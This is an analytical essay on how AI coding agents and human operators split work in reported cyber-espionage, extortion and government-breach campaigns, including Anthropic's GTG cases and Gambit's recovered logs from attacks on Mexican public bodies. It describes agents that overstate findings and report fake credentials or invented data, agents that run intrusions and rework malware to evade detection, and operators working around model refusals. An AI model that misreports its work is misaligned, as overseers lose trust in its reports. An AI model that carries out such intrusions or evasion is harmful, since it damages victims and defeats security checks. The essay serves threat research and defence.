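# Where autonomous AI agents hand work back to humans in real misuse campaigns

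## What counts as a handoff, and why it matters

Criminals and state-backed groups now use AI agents for much of the work of breaking into computer networks, which skilled people used to do by hand. People still choose the targets, approve certain steps, and sometimes finish a job that the agent could not. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one sequence in which the agent spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, the agent collected data for two to six hours and a person reviewed the results for five to twenty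 minutes.

Those few minutes are hard to interpret because the reviewer may have supplied skill that the agent lacked, or may only have given permission to an agent that could have carried on alone.

An agent is an AI model that takes a goal, uses tools and carries out many steps without a new instruction for each. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition and uses a looser one, any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The operator is the person who directs an agent during a campaign. A handoff is any point where work or a decision passes from the agent to a person, and a stall is a point where the agent cannot get further with its task. Partial autonomy means that an agent does much of the work and a person does the rest.

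"Handoff" needs a careful definition partly because AI developers have written the human role into their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of leading AI companies, identifies two thresholds that recur across its members' rules. The first is whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is whether it can run an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The second threshold became relevant within months, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" level. One way a model can reach that level is by being able to find and exploit previously unknown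 flaws in many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention".

A person in the process also limits scale. Full automation would remove that bottleneck and could let attackers run far more operations at once, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a person who only clicks "yes" provides little restraint. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) judge that an agent that needs a simple approval during a risky task poses similar risks to one that completes the task alone.

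Handoffs affect uplift just as directly. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. According to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the term "uplift study" does not specify a study's design or the quantity it measures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is what people achieve with the AI and H is what they achieve with ordinary tools such as web search. If an experienced intruder could compromise two networks a month without an agent and six with one, U is 3. A novice who could compromise none without an agent has an H of zero, and if the agent enables that novice to complete an attack, the paper treats the ratio as infinite and as the mark of a new capability. But if the agent stalls on a step that the expert can do by hand and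 the novice cannot, the expert can continue while the novice still achieves nothing.

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what abilities, by what route and with what result. The skill a person needs at a handoff is one of those abilities. An analyst who overlooks a takeover by an expert will overestimate how many people could follow the route, and one who mistakes an optional approval for a necessary contribution will underestimate it.

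### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. The attackers choose a target and survey it from outside to learn what systems it runs and where they might be weak. They get in, often through a single machine or account, then move through the network towards whatever is valuable, gaining wider access as they go. They take data and then profit from it. Criminal groups use it for extortion or sell it, while intelligence services read it. Real operations skip stages and return to earlier ones. Specialists also divide the sequence into more steps. ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has fifteen top-level categories for attacks on business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. An agent may need no human help at one stage and stall at the next, so a statement about how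 autonomous it was means little unless we know which stage it refers to.

### Five events that reports run together

Accounts of AI-enabled attacks use phrases such as "human intervention" for very different events. An analyst can tell them apart by asking whether the agent had stalled and who, if anyone, continued the task. The examples below are invented.

| Event | Had the agent stalled? | What happens to the task | Illustration |
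|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | No | The agent waits for permission, as the operator planned | The agent finishes surveying a retailer and waits until the operator agrees to a break-in. |
| Takeover | Yes | A person resumes the same task | The agent cannot get beyond the first machine in a law firm's network, so the operator continues by hand. |
| Redirection | Yes | The operator gives the agent a different task or target | The agent makes no headway against a bank, and the operator points it at a hotel chain. |
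| Abandonment | Yes | Nobody continues | The agent stops halfway through a university's network, and the operator never comes back to it. |
| Planned transfer | No | Another team continues, by prior arrangement | The agent finishes collecting a ministry's files, and analysts who were waiting for them begin to read. |

An approval gate is evidence of how cautious the operator is, or of who in the group has authority, but only weak evidence about the agent. In the 2025 campaign, people approved the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. An operator can also refuse approval and pick another target. To an outside observer, this would look like a redirection, even though the agent never stalled.

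Takeovers are the most informative handoffs for estimating risk. A takeover shows where the agent got stuck and, if the person then succeeds, which skill it lacked. Redirection and abandonment also show a limit of the agent, but not whether the operator could have done the step. The operator may have lacked the skill too, or may have reasonably judged a new target to be easier, since an agent can try many organisations with little extra effort. In these cases the person makes a decision but does none of the work, and an abandonment may only mean that the person lost interest.

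Planned transfers make the word "handoff" ambiguous. In its account of the 2025 campaign, Anthropic used it for work passed between people. Records the agent wrote let one operator pick up from another, and the evidence suggested that the group later gave its continuing access to additional teams. People can divide work this way without AI, and their doing so doesn't show where the agent would have stopped.

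### What "80% autonomous" can mean

The best-known figure from the 2025 campaign is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but sources differ on what that percentage measures. In its full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical operations" and "all tactical work", and put the human share at 10–20% of "total effort". In a shorter announcement, it applied the figure to "the campaign". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applied it to "the effort involved in an intrusion". Tactical work would normally exclude choosing the targets and building the software framework that ran the agent, both of which people did.

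A percentage of autonomy can be a share of commands, effort, elapsed time or decisions. The four percentages are very different for this campaign.

Measured by number of commands, the agent accounts for nearly all the actions. At its peak it made thousands of requests, while Anthropic estimated that people had perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. Even with only 2,000 requests and six human interventions, the agent's share of actions would be 99.7%. But this count gives a trivial query the same weight as the order to break in.

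Measured by elapsed time, the agent's share of the work ranges from about 86% to 99%, calculated from the hours and minutes in the two sequences above. Oddly, a faster agent scores lower on this measure. If the agent cuts four hours of work to one and the person still reviews for ten minutes, the agent's share falls from 96% to 86%. Similarly, Anthropic treats the length of an uninterrupted run in ordinary Claude Code use as an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because more capable models may finish the same work sooner.

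Most readers probably take the 80–90% to mean effort, which is the hardest of the four to define precisely. It could mean the hours a skilled person would need to do the same work unaided. Anthropic inferred its figure from the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, and published no formula. All three describe traffic to the model, which is a poor guide to how hard the people were working elsewhere.

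The agent's share of the decisions depends on which ones count. People made all the critical decisions, so the agent's share is zero if only those count. Its share is large if every small choice counts, such as which stolen credentials open which service.

The same spread appears in measurements of ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in each and assign them to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), and each of their prompts set off about ten actions by the agent. The agent's share could therefore be accurately reported as about 30%, 80% or 91%, depending on whether one counts planning decisions, execution decisions, or prompts and actions.

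### Why a person's presence proves little

Even with a well-defined percentage, we would not know whether the agent needed the person at all. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers can make separately from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer requires it to consult someone before each action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, also separates autonomy from capability. Feng and colleagues sort agents by the user's role, from "operator" (here a user who does the planning and calls on the agent for help) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their "approver" role covers both stalls, where the agent reaches a failure it cannot resolve, and approval gates, where a consequential action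 needs the user's approval.

Data from legitimate use show how much human involvement comes from habit and default settings. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% among users with around 750 sessions. When the agent stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of stops, and requests for approval for 11%. In 7% of the cases where people interrupted the agent, they wanted to take the next step themselves. In a log, these sessions would look like takeovers, with a person continuing the agent's task, even though the agent had not stalled. An AI model classified the reasons for stops and interruptions, so those percentages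 are approximate, and attackers may behave differently from programmers.

In the 2025 campaign, humans had to check the agent's results because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The published figures for time spent on human review do not separate checking results from giving permission.

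Stalls are even harder to see. An AI company sees little beyond the use of its own models. If an agent gets stuck and the operator finishes the job by hand or with another company's model, the company sees only that the conversation ended, as it would if the operator had given up or got everything they wanted. When software uses its models through an API, Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into one session, and an agent that appears to run alone may have a human reviewing its work later. In the 2025 campaign, the group targeted roughly thirty organisations and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, but its account does not cover how the other attempts ended. Some may have stalled and then been redirected or abandoned, and those would be among the most useful cases to know about.

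Outsiders can do little to fill such gaps. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, a news report on the reception of Anthropic's findings, quotes several security specialists who doubted that the attacks had been so autonomous. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would help other defenders recognise the same intruders. Those traces would help confirm that the intrusions took place, but they might not show whether an agent or a person sent a given command, since either can leave the same mark on a victim's system.

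The field has also lacked a standard way to record the human role. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, matched 13,873 observations from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and reported that it had no identifier for AI-directed execution with no human intervention. In October 2026 MITRE added techniques that involve AI, though its release notes do not mention a way to record who took each step. In MITRE's entry for the 2025 campaign, the attackers' approval before data left the network appears only in the free-text note to one technique, so a researcher who tallies techniques across many cases would count the data's removal without seeing that a person had authorised it.

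## What AI companies saw in their own records

Much of the public evidence about human involvement in AI-enabled attacks comes from model providers, the companies whose models the attackers used. A provider has the requests sent to its model, the replies, and the time of each. An agent's tools send their results back to the model, so the provider can often tell whether a command worked. It learns of work done by hand or on another company's model only if someone gives its model the results.

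Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, describes a team in northern Yemen that was using Claude, Anthropic's model, to write guidance software for a rocket. The team test-fired one and came back to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic inferred that the test had failed. If the engineers had taken the problem to a different model, Anthropic might never have learned of the failure.

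Attackers also spread their activity across accounts. One operator in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts. Several intruders used stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, which mixed their requests with those of the keys' owners. If a provider finds only some of the accounts, an agent's work on a missing account could look like work done by hand or like an abandoned attack. Providers fill some of these gaps by sharing information. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya.

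### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic gives each actor it catches a "Generative Threat Group" (GTG) number. GTG-1002 is the state-linked group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. According to Anthropic, its roughly thirty targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

A person started a campaign by entering a target. A software framework that the group had built then split the attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to instances of Claude Code, tracked the results and moved from one phase to the next. Some of the work that Anthropic credited to AI may therefore have been ordinary automation that people had written in advance.

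Before breaking into a network, the agent wrote up its findings and waited for approval, the first of three the group required. It had already tested whether the weakness was usable, so it needed this approval to enter the network but not for the first hostile act against it.

Anthropic gives two accounts of when the agent needed human approval to use stolen credentials. In its overview, Anthropic says people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through a network. In its account of that phase, it says they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Under the second arrangement, the agent could have moved through most of a network without waiting for human approval.

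People decided what to take and keep before data left the network. In Anthropic's example, however, the agent downloaded the results to a "local system" before people reviewed them. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim's network before anyone approved its removal.

Anthropic's account of the campaign contains no takeover. The company mentions that campaigns could resume after interruptions, but not what had interrupted them.

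The strongest evidence is that the agent, rather than a person, sent the individual commands. Anthropic saw sustained rates of several operations per second, which no person could have typed. It also saw a large disparity between the amount of data going into the model and the amount of text coming out, and took this as a sign that the agent was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for someone to read. But the traffic would have looked the same if a person had been watching the whole time. Anthropic's announcement originally gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

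### Do the human minutes add up?

Anthropic put the human share at 10–20% of total effort, but its two timed examples mostly imply a smaller share. The table below shows the person's share of the combined working time across the full range of the published figures and at their midpoints.

| Sequence | Agent's time | Person's time | Person's share, full range | Person's share, midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
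| Finding and using a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% | 3.8% |
| Collecting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% | 5.0% |
| Both together | 3–10 hours | 7–30 minutes | 1.2–14% | 4.5% |

The person's share reaches 10% only when the agent is near its fastest and the reviewer near their slowest. If one campaign contained both sequences, each at the midpoint of its time range, the agent would have worked for six and a half hours and the person for about 19 minutes. A human share of 10% would require about 43 minutes, and 20% about 98, so roughly 25 to 79 minutes of human work would be missing from the examples.

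Some of the human effort probably went into choosing targets, setting up the framework and checking the agent's claims, none of which Anthropic timed. Anthropic may also have given a minute of human judgement more weight than a minute of scanning, since it was estimating effort rather than time. Either explanation would reconcile the figures, but Anthropic has not published enough to choose between them.

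The human times are also less certain than the agent's. Anthropic does not explain how it measured them. A provider can time the gap between an agent's report and the next instruction, but the person may have spent only one minute of a ten-minute gap reading. People may also have read earlier results while the agent was still working, and that time would not appear as a gap.

Even so, the reviewers probably weren't redoing the work themselves, since a person could hardly redo hours of technical work in ten or twenty minutes. But we can infer little from the length of a review about whether the reviewer needed expertise to give a sensible answer.

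### When the agent reported success it had not had

The group had a practical reason to review Claude's work. Anthropic found that Claude overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work, and occasionally made up data or presented public information as a critical discovery.

These errors make it harder to tell an approval gate from a stall. An agent that falsely reports having a working password is stuck on that route but doesn't ask for help, so an analyst who searched the log for such requests would miss the failure. It would come to light when someone tried the password or a reviewer at the next gate noticed the problem. A gate that the group set up to give permission may therefore also have caught failures.

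Some of the errors also take more knowledge to catch than others. Almost anyone can find out that a password fails, but the reviewer has to know something about the target to recognise that a supposedly secret document is public or that a seemingly impressive finding is trivial.

Anthropic published no error rates and does not describe what the group did after finding an error. Someone may have completed the step by hand, which would be a takeover. They may instead have sent the agent back to the task or moved on to another target. These possibilities imply very different levels of human skill.

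### What outside researchers doubted

Some early critics said that agents could not do what Anthropic described. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. The article reported that many researchers compared AI to hacking toolkits that had existed for decades without making attacks much more severe.

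Anthropic's September 2026 report weakens this objection. It describes groups of agents that worked against several victims at once for hours or days. These cases come from the same company, so they do not independently confirm the 2025 account, but they make it harder to argue that the technology was not capable of such a campaign.

Given the small number of successes, Ars Technica asked whether the group would have broken into more organisations if people had done more of the work. To answer that, we would need to know how often a similar group succeeds without an agent, and Anthropic offered no such comparison. The agent may have performed worse than skilled people on each target, or it may have let the group attempt many targets it would otherwise have ignored.

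Others questioned the company's motives. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "marketing guff" but also called AI "a super boost". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its models, and its report recommends AI for cyber defence. That is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't show which parts of the account are wrong.

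In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, saw "a hybrid model" in which people supervised critical decisions. She doubted the 90% figure because complex phases of an attack are difficult to chain together without human validation, and she pointed to false credentials that needed "manual correction".

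Anthropic had described humans validating results, which means checking whether they are right. Correcting results is a stronger claim, because it means humans did some of the agent's work. If the attackers regularly repaired results by hand, the campaign included takeovers that the headline percentage doesn't count. Mitrokotsa was commenting on published reports, not logs of her own, so her wording can't establish whether this happened.

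Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the account was plausible but probably overstated. He found the agent's errors and the low number of compromised targets believable. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but the AI's coordination of them was new. All three could accept that an agent did a lot of the work and that people made the important decisions. They disagreed mainly about how much of the agent's work counted as autonomy.

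BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer. But CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Anthropic and outside specialists said effective AI-driven attacks still required skilled people. Anthropic's own report warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. The two statements are consistent only if "potentially" refers to future models or to less effective attacks.

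In September 2026 Anthropic published the kind of technical traces critics had found lacking, for several of its new cyber cases but not for the 2025 campaign.

### An earlier extortion case

In an earlier case, how autonomous the agent appears depends heavily on Anthropic's wording. The company's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The operator gave the agent standing instructions about preferred methods. According to Anthropic, the agent still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take, and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*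 quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

In November, Anthropic wrote that "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations" in this earlier case, to show how far GTG-1002 had gone beyond it. Both descriptions of the earlier case could be true if the operator gave frequent instructions and the agent decided most of what happened in between. But only the August report would lead a reader to think the case was close to fully autonomous. Anthropic published no count of instructions or decisions, so readers can't tell which description gives the more accurate impression.

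The August report also contains a rare hint that targets were abandoned. One example of the agent's working summaries lists commercial companies under "abandoned targets", and the work then turns to a government financial institution. The example, which Anthropic labels as simulated, doesn't explain the change. At most, it suggests that the operator gave up on some victims and pursued others.

### The cases from 2026

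Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, and its cyber section includes both spies and criminals. In the least autonomous cases, people used Claude as an engineering assistant to write malicious software. In others, the agent acted directly on victims' networks while a person chose each target. In the most autonomous cases, several agents worked in parallel with minimal supervision. Unlike Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, the report can't be used to estimate how common each arrangement is, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases.

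| Case | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, espionage linked to the Russian state | Ran phishing workflows and parts of intrusions, organised stolen data, and reworked malware that security products had detected | Chose targets and revised the instructions behind the workflows |
| GTG-10007, espionage by Chinese-speaking operators | Looked for software flaws, surveyed networks and collected documents, sometimes while the operators were away | Developed the workflows, used their results and took part in intrusions |
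| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | Explored victims' systems and extracted data | Set general goals and made money from the results |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation | Tested and attacked web applications, in one workflow without supervision | Defined the scope of the work for each target |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and checked findings | Selected political targets and published stolen data |

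A group's degree of autonomy can vary from task to task, so a single label for each group would hide a lot of variation. Anthropic gives GTG-20006, which targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as its example of an operation in which a person made each targeting decision. The same group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files with no human involvement.

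Anthropic writes that the person running GTG-20006's phishing workflows stepped in mainly when the workflows' instructions needed refining. Someone who repairs a workflow and restarts it contributes skill but doesn't take over the task, because the agent resumes it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the revisions followed stalls or were routine improvements, so the person's contribution could have been anything from occasional tidying to work the operation depended on.

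Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat intelligence team published a report in July 2026 on the method the group used to steal from hotel guests and infect their devices. This outside report makes the attacks more credible, but it is less helpful for understanding how people and agents divided the work.

GTG-10007 comes closer to a visible handoff. Its operators, who probably lived in the Chinese city of Changsha and included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. Their automated research ran around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The operators mainly developed the system and used its results, but they also stepped in once the group had access to a target's network, whether through the automated workflows or through weak or stolen credentials. The agent then kept working inside the network alongside them.

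In that description, a promising opportunity seems to have attracted the operators' attention, and nothing suggests that the agent had stalled. Anthropic says the group concentrated its hands-on work exclusively on victims in China, although its automated workflows had targets around the world. It also reports that the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. If both statements are accurate, agents obtained those records without hands-on help, and the operators' hands-on work in China reflected their priorities more than the agents' limits. Anthropic does not make this argument, and "exclusively" may just be loose wording.

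The operators in GTG-50014 seem to have been less able to help an agent that got stuck. In one theft, an affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which are digital passes to business accounts, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic states that agents did nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often gave the agent a general goal and left the details to it, and Anthropic believes that they may not have understood the systems they were attacking. They could have redirected or abandoned a stalled task, but would probably have struggled to take it over. This is an inference from their reported knowledge, as Anthropic describes no such stall.

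But it describes many failures. GTG-50029 had 42 tracked targets and gained internal access to at least 14, so there may be up to 28 that it never entered. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. We don't learn in either case whether a person attempted what the agent could not do.

News coverage can make this gap harder to notice. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said that GTG-20006 "hit" more than twenty organisations, but Anthropic's count included organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or surveys. The article also repeated the claim that agents did nearly all of the work in the token theft, but left out Anthropic's caveat that people still made some of the decisions.

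### The decisions people kept

According to Anthropic, people remained heavily involved in the decisions that mattered most to them: choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen material into money. In the 2025 extortion campaign, an agent had already helped set the size of the demands, and the cases do not show that agents were incapable of these tasks. It seems more likely that operators kept these decisions because they determine who gets attacked and who gets paid, though Anthropic did not report the operators' reasons.

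Human approval before a break-in was easier to do without. GTG-1002 had required it in 2025, but GTG-50020 ran an automated process that looked for weaknesses in live systems and exploited them without human supervision. GTG-50020 also used a workflow that a person directed target by target.

Some of the checking had also become automated. GTG-50020's human-directed workflow automatically re-tested findings before adding them to a report, and GTG-50029 used agents to vet findings from different AI models. So a person was not always needed to catch the false claims that Anthropic had called an obstacle in 2025. Anthropic does not report how many errors still got through, or whether newer models made fewer.

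Influence operations and fraud in the same report similarly mixed human direction with automation. Staff and contractors producing material for Russian state media used Claude as a sub-editor within an existing, professionally edited newsroom. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had agents that could keep producing content without a person directing each session, but a committee approved the work and human correctors passed it to managers. The Bangladeshi fake-news operation needed much less attention, since its operator had set up software that requested stories in fixed batches and queued finished videos months ahead. The clearest division of labour was in a network of fraudulent dating apps, which used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its owners also hired gig workers for live video calls and social media follows, which Claude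 could not do. If a worker selected a reply in a conversation, it replaced Claude's automatic one, though another AI model suggested the worker's replies. The owners had planned this arrangement, so a worker's involvement did not mean that an agent had unexpectedly stalled. Anthropic notes that it cannot see what happens once an influence campaign is live and relies on outside research for that.

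Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of damage, calling autonomy and harm "separate axes". More autonomy lets an operation run faster and reach more victims at lower cost, but severity depends on many other factors. Several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step. Anthropic doesn't identify them or explain how it ranked severity, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. GTG-10007's work still illustrates the difference between autonomy and harm. The group had thirteen agents collecting material on a schedule with no person in the loop, about as autonomous as any activity in the report, and much of what they gathered was publicly available. The group did far more obvious harm when it broke into an education company and took students' personal data in bulk.

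## Files recovered from the attack on Mexican public bodies

An attacker's computers can hold records that the model provider never sees. A coding agent's session log contains the person's instructions, the commands the agent ran and their results. Nearby files may include the agent's notes, its scripts and the output of other models. With all of these, a researcher can look for where the agent failed and read what the person did next, so recovered logs are probably the closest view of a handoff that an outsider can get.

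Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, obtained files from a campaign against nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The victims were the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, Mexico City's civil registry and health department, four state governments, and Monterrey's water utility. According to VentureBeat, Gambit found the campaign while testing new threat-hunting methods. It published its findings in April 2026 in a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts this case, in which researchers recovered material from servers the attacker controlled, with the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected only through its own monitoring.

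The conversations matter more than the scripts. Researchers who studied a separate campaign against Brazilian financial firms had mainly scripts and programs, including nine numbered versions of the attackers' own tool. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* treats these versions as continuous development. But Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw attempts to install all nine within two hours and thought the installation had probably kept failing. A log of the attackers' conversations could have shown which explanation was right, and whether a person or a model fixed the problem.

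Unit 42 faced the same difficulty with an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation, which it discusses alongside Gambit's case. The attackers struggled to collect files and tried a series of slightly altered scripts. Unit 42 concluded from these scripts and a chat interface for AI models on the attackers' server that they had relied on models to get past the failures, but it did not cite a recorded exchange. If Unit 42 is right, a model helped when a person got stuck, which is the opposite of a person taking over from an agent.

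### How far others confirm Gambit's account

Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, but Trend Micro's findings are the best reason to believe Gambit's account. Trend Micro found a server that the attacker had left exposed, read conversations between the attacker and the agent, and matched its technical traces to the ones Gambit had published. The conversations cover attacks on six government bodies between 27 December and 4 January. The two companies reached their conclusions separately, but they may have read some of the same files, because Trend Micro doesn't say whether Gambit had examined the same server.

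The denials concern whether the attacker got in and took data, not how the person and the agent divided the work. The two questions are connected because Claude had exaggerated its successes in the 2025 campaign, and an analyst who relied on the agent's summaries could repeat such claims. The results that victims' systems returned are better evidence than those summaries.

Files like these also come from an unrepresentative group of attackers. Check Point Research says that every operation in its digest was discovered through the attackers' own security mistakes or providers' monitoring, not the victims' defences. Attackers who leave their servers open may supervise their agents less carefully than others do, or need more help from them.

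### What Gambit counted

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* quotes Gambit's inventory of the recovered material. The inventory lists 1,088 logged prompts, which led to 5,317 commands that AI ran in 34 sessions on victims' live systems. Gambit also found more than 400 attack scripts and 2,597 intelligence reports that OpenAI's model had written. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands.

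Several averages follow from these totals.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per prompt | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | 4.9 |
| Prompts per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | 156 |
| Prompts per victim, if spread evenly | 1,088 ÷ 9 | 121 |
| Agent's share of all prompts and commands | 5,317 ÷ 6,405 | 83% |

In Anthropic's study of ordinary programming, each prompt led to about ten actions, roughly twice as many as in the Mexican campaign. The campaign's operator may therefore have let the agent do less between prompts than a typical programmer does. The comparison is rough because the actions counted in that study may not all be commands of the kind Gambit counted.

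The 83% is close to Anthropic's figure for the 2025 espionage campaign, but the two operations seem to have been run very differently. Anthropic estimated that people made only a handful of critical decisions in each of the 2025 hacking campaigns, while the operator in the Mexican attack typed an average of 121 prompts per victim. Gambit called the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation" (quoted in Miranda, 2026, *USMCA in the age of AI*). Most of the 121 prompts were presumably not critical decisions, so the difference in human control is smaller than the difference between these counts, by an amount that depends on what the prompts were for.

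### Why a prompt is not a handoff

In many prompts, the operator passes work or a decision to the agent. VentureBeat reports that the attackers kept asking Claude where else to find government identities and which other systems to target. They were inviting the agent to make part of a decision that people had usually kept for themselves in Anthropic's cases. In other prompts, the operator asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of Gambit's report.

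Trend Micro found that the operator interrupted and corrected the agent whenever it strayed from the intended direction. The operator was exercising control, but the agent hadn't necessarily stalled, and it kept the task afterwards. Claude also refused some requests, which was closer to a handoff because the operator had to decide what to do next each time. None of the published totals separates corrections from prompts that followed a refusal.

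A count of prompts can also miss handoffs, since an operator who gives up on a target may type nothing. Approvals are easy to miss too, because some may have been given in advance. According to SOCRadar, the operator had approved certain command patterns before attacking any live system, so the agent may have run those commands without pausing.

Counting prompts also leaves out standing instructions, which would make the agent look more independent than it was. After the agent had gained full control of a server at a civil registry, it took further steps that nobody had requested in that session. Check Point Research found these steps consistent with instructions that the operator had set up earlier to apply to every session.

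The averages also don't show the order of events. Suppose the operator typed one prompt in one session and the agent ran 150 commands, while in another the operator typed 63 prompts and the agent ran 162. Together, the two sessions would match Gambit's averages almost exactly, but the operator's role would have been very different in each. To find a stall, an analyst needs to know what the agent tried, what came back, and who acted next, in sequence.

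SOCRadar reproduces part of such a sequence, a log from Gambit in which Claude edited an attack script eight times in seven minutes. The agent was evidently not succeeding fully, but it was still making progress and so had not stalled. It is less clear who worked out the fixes, because SOCRadar credits Claude with the edits in its caption but describes the attacker revising the scripts in its main text. The operator supplied much of the skill if they were reading the errors and suggesting a fix each time, but may have done little more than wait if Claude diagnosed its own mistakes.

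### Who sent the other commands

Hackread and SOCRadar both repeat the figure that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands, but neither explains what made up the remaining quarter. If the 5,317 commands are that 75%, the campaign involved about 7,090 remote commands, and someone or something other than Claude Code ran roughly 1,770 of them.

Not all of it should be credited to the human attacker. Trend Micro reports that the campaign used conventional vulnerability scanners. These need no agent and little human attention once they are running. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote in full and that could act without Claude. It became the attacker's central tool inside victims' networks. If the attacker started that program by hand, its commands could reasonably count as the attacker's work, as Claude's,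 or as ordinary automation.

The break-ins are better evidence of what the person could do. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports, citing Gambit, that the attackers compromised several of the victim organisations with manual hacking methods. These would be takeovers if the agent had tried first and failed, but Cybersecurity Dive doesn't describe any earlier attempt by the agent or identify the victims. The operator may instead have started by hand because it was easier, or have broken in before involving the agent. Trend Micro describes something much like the second possibility, in which the attackers first established access and then told the agent to extend it, so the work passed from the person to the agent.

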